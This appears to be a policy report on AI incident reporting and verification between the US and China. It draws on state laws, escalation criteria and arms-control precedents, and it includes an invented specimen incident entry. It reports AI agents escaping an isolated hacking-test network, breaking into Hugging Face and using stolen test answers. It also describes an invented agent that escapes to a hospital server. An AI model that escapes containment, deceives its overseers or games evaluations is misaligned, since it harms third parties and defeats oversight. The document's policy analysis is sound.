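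Neither state requires much detail. Developers must report the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. They may amend a report when they learn more. The public cannot obtain these reports through freedom-of-information requests and will see only yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Each state may share reports with other public bodies, but neither has to tell the federal government, which would be the one to alert China.

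If the federal government wrote a reporting rule to supply the US–China incident channel, a company could meet its federal and state duties with one report, provided the states accepted that rule in place of their own. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the rule is at least substantially equivalent, aims at catastrophic risk, and has the state office's approval. California has a similar provision.

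### How a definition can miss a serious event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated network and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois would require a company to report such an event. The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, but only California's law was in force at the time.

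An event can meet this definition in four ways, three of which require actual harm. Two of these are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it met none of these three conditions.

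The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every means available. The condition about evaluations was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because an attack that causes little damage falls far short of mass casualties.

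They concluded that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the event, though it did so voluntarily. Their article is a legal opinion from July, when little was public about how the agents had behaved, and a court might read the clause differently. Their broader criticism holds either way. A company can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how much danger this revealed, and a report should help to answer those questions.

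New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, had a wider definition that covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists several examples, including a model that acts without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The failure of OpenAI's isolated network was of the second kind, so the break-in would have fitted the earlier wording more easily. The governor signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), partly to bring the law closer to California's.

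Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what the government can learn from an event. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. This would produce many more reports, so they would keep most of them short and reserve detailed disclosure for a narrower group of events. The same approach would suit a shared record, because a brief entry takes little effort and the parties can ask for evidence when an event looks serious.

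### When to tell another government

Most incidents that a national office hears about will not concern other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for picking out those that do:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does the event belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the government escalates at once, whether or not anyone was harmed.
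4. Does the event share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing the event require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

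Officials can escalate an event, which requires countries to coordinate a response. Otherwise, they either send an alert to share information or discard the event. Immediate escalation has a precedent in public health, where World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten past incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI led to immediate escalation. Sexual deepfakes made without consent, which a single AI tool was producing at about 6,700 an hour, did not meet the third criterion for immediate escalation. They led to escalation because of the severity of the harm, but only after the researchers grouped the images under the fourth criterion, since any one image would have scored too low. The EU and California definitions,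 by contrast, assess each incident separately.

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten test incidents themselves, and ten cases cannot show how often the criteria would produce needless alerts. Needless alerts could lead a receiving government to stop reading alerts altogether. The criteria also handle lasting conditions badly. If many people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, there is no single event to report, even though the harm crosses borders every day. For these cases, the researchers suggest reporting an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Excluding military uses is a problem for any record shared between the United States and China, because the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns those uses.

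A short policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets out a simpler rule for the two countries. Each government would report within 48 hours of an AI incident that did any of the following:

- killed or seriously harmed more than one person
- caused economic losses of more than $200,000
- seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour

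The report would go through existing secure national contact points. It would contain a model card (a standard description of the system), the nature of the failure, whether it was contained, a summary of its effects, and the planned follow-up. Developers from both countries would review the reports in a joint working group. The memo recommends a voluntary, confidential system without penalties because the two governments distrust each other.

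The memo's financial threshold is 5,000 times lower than the $1 billion in the state laws, so an ordinary fraud could reach it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a scam in which general-purpose AI helped criminals obtain $25.6 million. The 48 hours also run from the incident, so a government that discovers a hidden intrusion a week later has already missed the deadline. And because reporting is voluntary, a government that reports nothing breaks no commitment. The memo describes a good way to exchange information about accidents, but it could not supply the notifications that a safety agreement needs.

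These rules would have different results in the invented hospital case, in which no patient was harmed. The California and New York laws would probably not require a report, and the EU rules would not either unless the intrusion had seriously disrupted the hospital. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the case could lead to immediate escalation because the developer had lost control of the agent. The 48-hour rule would apply if the two governments counted the hospital as critical infrastructure and the breach as serious. For an agreement like the one between A and B, the simplest trigger is the intrusion, because officials can quickly establish that an agent entered a foreign network, whereas the harm may take weeks to assess.

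### A specimen entry

A shared record can help the parties learn from accidents and hold each other to their promises, but these two purposes can conflict. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine industries, note that few systems serve both purposes, partly because fear of penalties discourages reporting. A and B could reduce the conflict by describing an incident in one entry and any possible breach in a separate, linked entry.

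The entry below describes a version of the hospital case in which the two governments disagree about the deadline. The state laws would require only the date, a reason, a short description and a note about internal use. The other fields draw on questions Arnold and Llerena found unanswered after the Hugging Face break-in, such as how secure the isolated network was, what the agents' instructions were and how quickly the company noticed. A statement counts as a fact only once both governments have accepted it. The entry lists each disputed claim with the party that makes it and the evidence that could settle it.

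| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | No. 14 of 2028, third version, 24 March 2028. A wrote the entry, and both governments hold the same copy. |
| Type | Incident. Entry No. 15 covers a possible breach of Article 5. There is no finding yet. |
| Commitments in force | Text of 1 January 2028. Article 2: companies test hacking skills only in an approved isolated network. Article 5: a government notifies the other within 72 hours of the time when it, or the company running the agent, has facts that support a reasonable belief that an agent has entered a network on the other's territory. |
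| Facts: events (UTC) | Company K began a test of an unreleased agent on 2 March at 22:40. On 3 March at 01:15 the agent left the isolated network through a maintenance port on a backup server. At 02:05 it logged in to the scheduling server of a hospital in B, using a password from a public website. It was last active there at 02:48. K's monitoring raised an alarm about outgoing traffic at 09:10, and K shut the agent down at 09:25. On 5 March at 14:00 K matched the traffic to the hospital's address. A notified B on 7 March at 16:00, and B told the hospital an hour later. |
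| Facts: safeguards | The inspector approved the network on 20 February but did not examine the maintenance port. K had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, as Article 2 permits during tests. The agent's instructions set a task inside the network and mentioned no outside system. |
| Facts: harm | The hospital reports no injuries and no cancelled appointments. Its staff spent 31 hours rebuilding the server. |
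| Evidence | E1: the agent's transcript, from K. A has read all of it, and B has a copy without the attack code. E2: the isolated network's traffic log, from K. E3: the hospital's login records. E4: the inspector's approval. Both governments have checked E2, E3 and E4. E5: the hospital's traffic log, which only B has checked. |
| Disputed claim 1: the deadline | B claims that the 72 hours began with the alarm on 3 March at 09:10, which would make the notification almost 31 hours late. A claims that the alarm showed only unexplained traffic and that the 72 hours began on 5 March at 14:00, which would put the notification 22 hours inside the deadline. K's internal messages from 3 to 5 March could settle this. |
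| Disputed claim 2: the data | A claims that the agent copied only a list of files. B claims that it also copied the appointment records of 212 patients. E5 shows a transfer of 40 megabytes at 02:31 but not what it contained. The missing part of E1 might. |
| A's follow-up | K has closed the port and will run no further tests until the inspector has approved the network again. A is checking whether other companies have the same weakness and will report by 15 April. |
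| B's reply, 22 March | B accepts the facts above and does not allege a breach of Article 2. It rejects A's account of the deadline. It also rejects A's account of the data, because a list of files would be much smaller than 40 megabytes. B asks for K's internal messages and the complete transcript. |
| Still open | A will give the messages to the inspector by 7 April. It has refused to release the attack code and has offered to let the inspector read the complete transcript at K's offices. B has until 31 March to answer that offer. |

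## How treaties give both parties the same data

In the specimen entry, governments A and B hold the same facts, and each has checked most of the evidence. Real governments have done this in several ways. Under the nuclear treaty New START, the United States and Russia told each other what weapons they had and let inspectors check a sample. The nuclear test-ban treaty has a worldwide network of instruments whose readings are open to all members. Members of the Open Skies Treaty photograph each other's territory from aircraft with people from both sides on board. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, two navies compare their accounts of encounters where both were present.

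### New START's list of missiles

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026, three years after Russia stopped exchanging data under it.

The record began with a complete declaration from each side. *New START ABA*, an American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that each country had to send its declaration within 45 days after the treaty took effect. The declaration gave the number of missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads at each base, each site's coordinates, and technical details such as the length of each type of missile. Each country then sent a complete update every six months. These updates described its forces as of 1 March and 1 September, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website.

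Between updates, each side had five days to notify the other of most changes, such as a missile's arrival at a base. Changes in the number of warheads, however, were revealed only by the six-monthly figures or by inspections.

The updates and notifications let each side check the other's arithmetic. Suppose Russia's update for 1 March showed 30 missiles in launchers at a base, and its notifications over the next six months reported five installed and two removed. The update for 1 September then had to show 33. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, so inspectors who read the identifiers could notice if two bases had secretly swapped missiles, even though both totals would still be right.

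The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to set up in 1987. The American center is in the State Department in Washington, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The centers have their own communications link and work around the clock. Both sides used the same forms, which the US Department of Defense has published. Each message had a reference such as RNC/SOA 12-0310/9. RNC stood for the Russian sender, SOA for the treaty, 12 for the year 2012, 0310 for the 310th message of that year, and 9 for the form that announced a missile's departure from a factory.

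Because the messages were numbered in sequence, a lost one left a visible gap. A separate field on the form referred back to earlier messages about the same item. If a message was unclear, the recipient had to send a numbered query, and the sender had to send a numbered answer. The original message, the query and the correction therefore all stayed in the record.

### One missile from factory to scrap

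The table follows an invented Russian missile, number 2207, through this system. The dates and reference numbers are also invented, but the forms and deadlines are real.

| Date | What Russia reports or the inspectors do | What the United States can check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2012 | Notification 12-0310, form 9: missile 2207 will leave the factory on 13 April. The minimum notice is 48 hours. | A satellite can watch the factory that day. |
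| 20 April 2012 | Notification 12-0338, form 3: missile 2207 reached a base on 17 April. The base now has four missiles outside launchers instead of three. | The identifier matches the one in notification 12-0310. |
| 6 June 2012 | Notification 12-0492, form 3: a crew put missile 2207 into a launcher on 3 June. | The base has one more missile in a launcher and one fewer outside, so its total is unchanged. |
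| 28 September 2012 | The six-monthly update, form 2, with data for 1 September. | The base's figures agree with the March update and the notifications since then. |
| 15 May 2014 | An American team visits the base. The Russian escort's list gives missile 2207 three warheads. | The team chooses this missile, reads its identifier and counts three warheads. |
| 4 February 2019 | Notification 19-0095, form 3: a crew took missile 2207 out of its launcher on 1 February. | The next update shows one missile fewer in launchers. |
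| 11 February 2019 | Notification 19-0112, form 21: Russia will start destroying the missile on 18 March. The minimum notice is 30 days. | The United States can plan a visit. |
| 20 March and 2 April 2019 | Forms 22 and 23: the work began on 18 March and ended on 29 March. A crew burned out the fuel and cut the first stage's casing in two. | The pieces stay in the open for 60 days so that satellites can see them. Inspectors may examine them for the first 30. |

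If Russia had instead fired the missile in a test, it would have announced the launch in advance using form 15. Either way, the United States would have known what happened to missile 2207.

### Declaring first and choosing afterwards

Inspectors compared a declaration with an actual site. The visiting country gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival, but normally named the base only after the team had landed. Within an hour of learning the base's name, the host had to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to contain one. It then had 24 hours to bring the team there.

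At the base, the escort gave the inspectors a written list of the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The inspectors chose one missile to check only after they received the list, so the host had to declare the number for every missile without knowing which one they would open.

Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than the host declares, and inspectors choose one missile at random on each visit. A single visit has a 10% chance of finding a false figure, and ten visits, the most that the treaty allowed each side in a year, have about a 65% chance. If only one missile in a hundred carries extra warheads, ten visits have less than a 10% chance. Inspections of this kind are therefore much more likely to detect widespread cheating than a few extra warheads. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) accepts that full inspections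 and data would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's exact number of warheads, but adds that the risk of detection could still deter a false declaration.

To protect its secrets during the count, the host could put covers over the warheads that hid their design but not their number. Inspectors could examine the covers beforehand. They could also measure objects, but they had to ask the host to take any photographs. The two countries kept inspectors out of shipyards, where the host could not adequately protect sensitive technology. When a submarine was in a shipyard for repair, the countries listed it at its home base and tracked it by satellite.

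Each visit ended with a written report in two originals, each in English and Russian. The report listed what the host had declared, what the inspectors had seen and any measurements. The inspectors could add comments or doubts, and the host could add clarifications. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each country kept one original. The specimen entry has the same basic form.

Each side could make another eight visits a year to places such as storage sites, repair facilities and sites no longer on the list. Inspectors had no right to search a place that had never been on the list, so each side had to use its own satellites and other intelligence to look for secret sites.

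By the spring of 2021, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. All the inspections took place before April 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them. Each side could make 18 a year, and *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both made all 18 in 2011. Nine years at 36 inspections a year comes to 324, so they must have used almost every inspection they were allowed. Notifications continued during the pandemic and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* gives a total of 23,609 by 7 April 2022, an average of almost six a day.

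Outsiders saw very little of this data. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* quotes an American official who said all the exchanges were classified. The United States gave an unclassified version of its own data to people who asked for it, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces notes. The treaty also barred inspectors from publishing what they learned unless both governments agreed. A shared record can therefore work for the parties while remaining closed to everyone else.

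### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the treaty's monitoring system and runs it.

The system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and about 90% of it was working in 2023. Members do not have to declare their own tests for it to work, because the stations pick up the effects of an explosion far away:

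- 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and the laboratories analyse some of the samples.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, mostly by satellite. The centre's computers look for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event. One way to estimate a station's distance from a seismic event is to compare the arrival times of different types of wave, which travel at different speeds. If one type travels at 8 kilometres per second and another at 4.5, the gap between their arrivals grows by about a second for every 10 kilometres they travel. A gap of 100 seconds therefore puts the source about 1,000 kilometres away. Distances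 from three stations are enough to fix its position on a map, and the centre normally uses more.

The waves also help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from two masses of rock sliding past each other. If both send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake therefore tends to produce stronger waves along the surface. Seismic data alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive material can. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the shock from North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon, so one faulty instrument could not have produced both results.

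The centre publishes automatic lists of events for its members within hours, and its analysts later issue a corrected bulletin. Members can use these bulletins or redo the analysis themselves, because all have equal access to the raw data and the processed results. A small country with no seismic network of its own can check the centre's work, or a larger country's accusation.

The centre may point out that an event looks natural, but it does not declare that a country has carried out a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to the member states. This makes it easier for rival governments to keep trusting the centre's data, since the centre never has to rule against one of them. But members can have overwhelming evidence of a test and still issue no common conclusion. Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around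 a suspicious event, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council will have to approve.

The host countries own and operate the stations, so a government can interrupt the data from its own territory. Several Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019. But signals from a large explosion also reach stations in other countries, which the government cannot switch off.

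The treaty also asks members to report chemical explosions equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible. Because the scientists then know the place and size of the explosion, they can use it to adjust their instruments.

### Aircraft with both sides on board

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Every member must accept a certain number of flights each year. The treaty had 34 members until the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

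The visiting country gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and presents the flight plan only after it has landed. The host can ask for changes for flight safety, but it can't close an area because something there is secret. The flight starts at least 24 hours after the crew presents the plan, so the host has time to hide things that are easy to move, but not an airfield or a tank factory.

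Other members can examine an aircraft and its sensors before its first treaty flight. In one test, the crew photographs targets of known size on the ground. The treaty allows ordinary photographs to show details down to 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Each camera has a minimum height because it captures finer detail when flown lower. For example, a camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so the crew may not use it below 2,000 metres.

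During the flight, the host's representatives sit in the aircraft and watch the crew use the sensors. If the host does not trust the visitors' aircraft, it can insist on providing its own, with sensors that meet the same standard. Both countries keep the images, and any other treaty member can buy a copy.

American spy satellites take sharper pictures than the Open Skies Treaty permits. But a government that relies on a secret satellite image may be unable to show it to the country it accuses, and that country can dismiss it as a fake. With an Open Skies photograph, the accused government already has its own copy, and its representatives watched the crew take it. The two governments therefore have less reason to argue about whether a building in the photograph exists, though they may still disagree about what it is for.

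### Two navies comparing notes

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely during the Cold War. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It bars commanders from staging mock attacks on the other side's ships and sets out signals for announcing manoeuvres.

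Under the agreement, each navy relies on its own logs, photographs, films and radar tracks, as there are no inspectors or common instruments. After a collision or other incident, each navy sends the other information about it through the naval attachés, the officers who represent the navies at their countries' embassies. Delegations from the two navies also meet once a year to review incidents and how the agreement is working.

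Suppose an American captain reports that a Soviet ship passed 100 metres in front of his ship, and the Soviet captain says it was 500. Officers at the review can compare the radar tracks and, since they know the Soviet ship's length, estimate the distance from a photograph. Neither navy has to accept the other's account, but each has to defend its own to people who know how ships behave.

The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. It calls for commanders to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, so the officers often discuss good seamanship rather than a clear breach. No one issues a finding, and the meetings are private. That privacy probably helped the reviews continue in the early 1980s, when relations between the two governments were very poor. It also means outsiders cannot easily tell how often the navies settled a dispute or how many incidents either one left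 out.

### A neutron detector that both sides accepted

Sometimes the parties need a measurement that neither can make by eye. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as identical on the outside. Inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile and with little disruption at the base.

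The Americans needed to know that the detector would detect a banned missile, and the Soviets needed to know that it would not reveal the design of a permitted warhead. The two countries dealt with a similar problem in the START treaty of 1991, New START's predecessor, by agreeing on the exact equipment. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector, a recording device, a stand, a measuring tape, a calculator and instruction manuals in English and Russian. It also specifies a counting time of either 150 or 1,000 seconds.

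The list also includes a small radioactive source that emits about 3,000 neutrons per second, which both sides could use to check whether the detector was working. If the detector normally caught one in every hundred of these neutrons, it would count about 4,500 in 150 seconds, and chance would usually change the result by less than 150. If it counted only 3,000, both sides would know something was wrong before anyone measured a missile. They could also calculate how often chance alone would produce a false alarm.

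New START also guarded against hidden functions by letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment every time they brought it into the country, to make sure it could do only what the inspection required.

### Who controls the instruments and the data

The designs differ in who owns the instruments, who holds the raw data and who decides what the data means.

| Design | Who owns the instruments | Who holds the raw data | Who interprets it |
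|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Each country owns its satellites. Inspectors use agreed tools, and the host takes any photographs. | Both countries hold the declarations, notifications and signed reports. Each keeps its satellite images. | Each government, which can raise questions in a joint commission |
| Test-ban network | The countries that host the stations | The data centre, and any member that wants a copy | The centre locates and describes events. Each member judges whether one was a nuclear test. |
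| Open Skies | The observing country, or the host if it provides the aircraft | The observing and observed countries, and any member that buys a copy | Each member |
| Incidents at Sea | Each navy | Each navy, which decides what to show the other | The two navies together, without a finding |
| INF neutron measurements | The inspecting country | Both countries | The inspectors, who compare the result with that of a permitted missile |

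In each of these arrangements, the country that might have broken the rules controls some of the evidence. The others can accept this if they have another way to check. The test-ban network has stations in many countries, Open Skies has people from both sides on the aircraft, and New START had surprise inspections. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the weakest safeguard, because a navy can leave out an embarrassing film, though the other navy may have filmed the same event.

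In the terms of the repeated-game models, satellite images are private signals, while a New START notification is a shared one. The 48-hour notice before a missile left the factory let the American government compare its secret image with a message that both governments held, and ask about any discrepancy without publishing the image.

### What AI lacks

New START depended on missiles being large, expensive and slow to build. When a missile left a base, that base had one fewer, and the other side could ask where it had gone. A developer that copies a model's weights to a second data centre still has the original, so there is no drop in the count to prompt the other side to ask about the copy.

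Identifiers are also less useful for models. A developer can calculate a short code that matches one exact set of weights, but even brief further training changes the weights and therefore the code. A hidden copy has the same code as the declared original, so the code cannot show how many copies exist.

Like missiles, the advanced chips that run AI models are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and each can have a serial number. Two governments could keep a list of chips much as the United States and Russia kept a list of missiles. Inspectors could then check that the chips were in their listed locations, but they would not learn from this what the chips were computing.

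The test-ban network depends on signals that spread beyond the control of the country that caused them. Training a model produces no comparable signal. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre answering customers' questions. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, however, leaves evidence abroad. In the hospital case, the login records were in B, so B could discover the intrusion without A's help and see that A had not reported it in time. If a company in A skipped an inspection and its agent stayed on networks in A, B would have no evidence of its own.

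Open Skies works for things that people can recognise from above. A photograph could show a new data centre with its cooling equipment and power lines, which might be enough to check a declaration of large sites. It could not show whether the company was training a new model there or had switched off a safeguard.

The neutron detector worked because a permitted missile and a banned one differed in a way that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works from its internal calculations, has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept.

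That comparison sets a higher standard for AI than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz want a method that detects harmful outcomes before they occur. The neutron detector could not predict harm either; it distinguished two missiles, one of which the negotiators had already decided to ban. An AI agreement could also use a rule that suits the available evidence, such as requiring a signed approval before every hacking test. But the rule may not match the danger very well. A banned missile was dangerous in itself, whereas an AI agent can escape from an approved network, as it did in the specimen entry.

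AI also changes much faster than missiles did. Under New START, a prototype missile usually became a new type, with its own entry, after its twentieth flight test or 30 days before deployment. The joint commission could add new categories of data without amending the treaty. AI companies release new models every few months, and a company could train, use and delete one between six-monthly updates. An AI record would therefore need prompt notifications even more than New START did.

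AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ownership. Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies are leading AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A government that signed New START could open its own bases to inspectors, but to give them the same access to an AI laboratory, it would need the company's consent or a law compelling the company to admit them.

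Of the four treaty designs, the Incidents at Sea Agreement would be the easiest to copy for AI, because it requires no new instruments and no access to the other side's facilities. The United States and China could add a yearly meeting of technical experts to their incident channel, and each side would bring its own logs of any intrusion that crossed the border. The logs would be harder to compare than two films of a collision, because an intruder can disguise where it came from. The method also works only if both sides detected the incident. If an agent escaped inside a Chinese or American laboratory and never reached a foreign network, only one side would have logs.

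## Where evidence about AI development comes from

If an incident or breach leaves no trace abroad, evidence of it has to come from machines or people in the country where it happened. Most proposals begin with the chips that run AI models, because training a leading model takes thousands of them.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces verification to two questions: whether a party's declared uses of computing power are what it says they are and follow the rules, and whether it has large uses that it has not declared. A use counts as large if it occupies thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. The scheme does not try to cover smaller uses.

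Suppose country A declares that a company trained a model on certain data at a certain data centre, and that the model passed a required test. Country B has to check four things: that this training took place, that the model has the properties the rules require, that the data centre did no other large job in the same period, and that A has no large data centre missing from its list. A party that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to get past. If B would catch a violation 90% of the time with three of these checks but only 20% of the time with the fourth, its chance of catching the cheating is about 20%.

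Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six sources of evidence. Three are technical (chip features, network taps and physical sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). They believe each could eventually answer both questions on its own, so a failure in one would not undermine the others.

### Three technical sources

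Some AI chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make a chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data went in and which model came out. The certificates would go into the shared record, and B could check the signatures itself. A related feature, confidential computing, would let B run an agreed test on A's model without B seeing the model or A seeing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

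Relying on a chip to report on its own work is difficult because B may not trust the company that designed or made the chip, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. If the parties had to replace four million insecure chips at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion.

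Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both parties can examine before installation. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. The sample may contain company secrets, so the record would hold only the method and result of the comparison. B could check the result by inspecting the taps and taking some apart. But a tap that could capture all the data passing between the chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

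The third technical source is a set of sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Their readings could go into the record without revealing many secrets, and the parties could test the instruments together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with neutron detectors. Power readings show how hard the chips worked but not what they were doing. Baker and colleagues would combine them with a second check, in which a computer cluster that both sides trust repeats random segments of the declared training and compares the results. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but the methods for interpreting their readings when a state is determined to cheat are unfinished. Precise accounts might also require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

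In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that parties could get around all three technical sources until research advanced substantially. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) still listed chip-use monitoring among the methods that need significant development.

### The accounts of one data centre

Compute accounting compares the work a data centre's chips did with the work its owner declared, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a data centre in A has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its capacity over a 30-day month is 7.2 million chip-hours. Power meters show that the chips were idle for 0.7 million of these and active for 6.5 million.

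B now has to work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. No job runs at a chip's full speed. The share of the maximum that goes into useful work, called utilisation, ranges from less than 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. The time that a job explains is therefore

chip-hours = declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

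For these chips the maximum is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour.

| Declared job | Operations | Estimated utilisation | Chip-hours explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 4.0 million |
| Smaller experiments | 0.36 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 0.5 million |
| Answering customers | 0.54 × 10²⁴ | 10% | 1.5 million |
| Total | 6.66 × 10²⁴ | | 6.0 million |

The declared jobs account for 6.0 million of the 6.5 million active chip-hours. The remaining 0.5 million chip-hours are equivalent to about 700 chips running all month.

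This gap may not be real. Suppose the power meters are accurate to within 1%, or 65,000 chip-hours, but each utilisation figure could be a tenth too high or too low. If the true figures are a tenth lower, the declared jobs needed 6.67 million chip-hours, which is more than the meters recorded, so there is no gap. If they are a tenth higher, the jobs needed only 5.45 million, and 1.05 million chip-hours are unexplained. Baker and colleagues would have B assume high utilisation so that it does not underestimate the gap, but this leads to more false alarms. For example, a company that reached 37% utilisation in training instead of 40%, and fell short by the same proportion on the other jobs, would have used all 6.5 million chip-hours on the jobs it declared.

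Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the size limit in the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements that would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the higher utilisation, one month's unexplained time at this data centre, 1.05 million chip-hours, is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which exceeds the lowest limit. Unexplained time would have to accumulate for about 50 years to reach the highest limit, or for five years at ten such centres.

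The entry in the shared record should give the meter readings, the declared jobs, the assumed utilisation and the resulting range, which here runs from zero to 1.05 million chip-hours. A bare "pass" or "fail" would leave out the assumed utilisation, which decides the result. B could then ask to examine the largest job more closely, for example by comparing its hourly power use with the normal pattern for such training. The accounts also depend on the declared operations being correct, so B would repeat parts of the training as well as read the meters.

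### What people can report

Building an advanced model involves many people. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as the staff who maintain the data centres. A formal whistleblower programme would let employees read some of what their employer has declared and meet the verifiers regularly in private, so that they could report anything false in the declaration.

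A whistleblower's report would enter the record as an allegation, with its date and any supporting documents but not the whistleblower's name. The accused party could reply, and B could look for independent support, such as a purchase order or an unexplained gap in the compute accounts. Without such support, the report is a warning of unknown reliability. Reports from two employees who heard the same rumour count as roughly one source.

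Whistleblower programmes could start quickly, because they need no new technology and governments have run similar ones for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But these whistleblowers usually report a company to a public authority. An employee who tells a rival government about a secret state project takes a much greater risk, and money may not be enough to outweigh it. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

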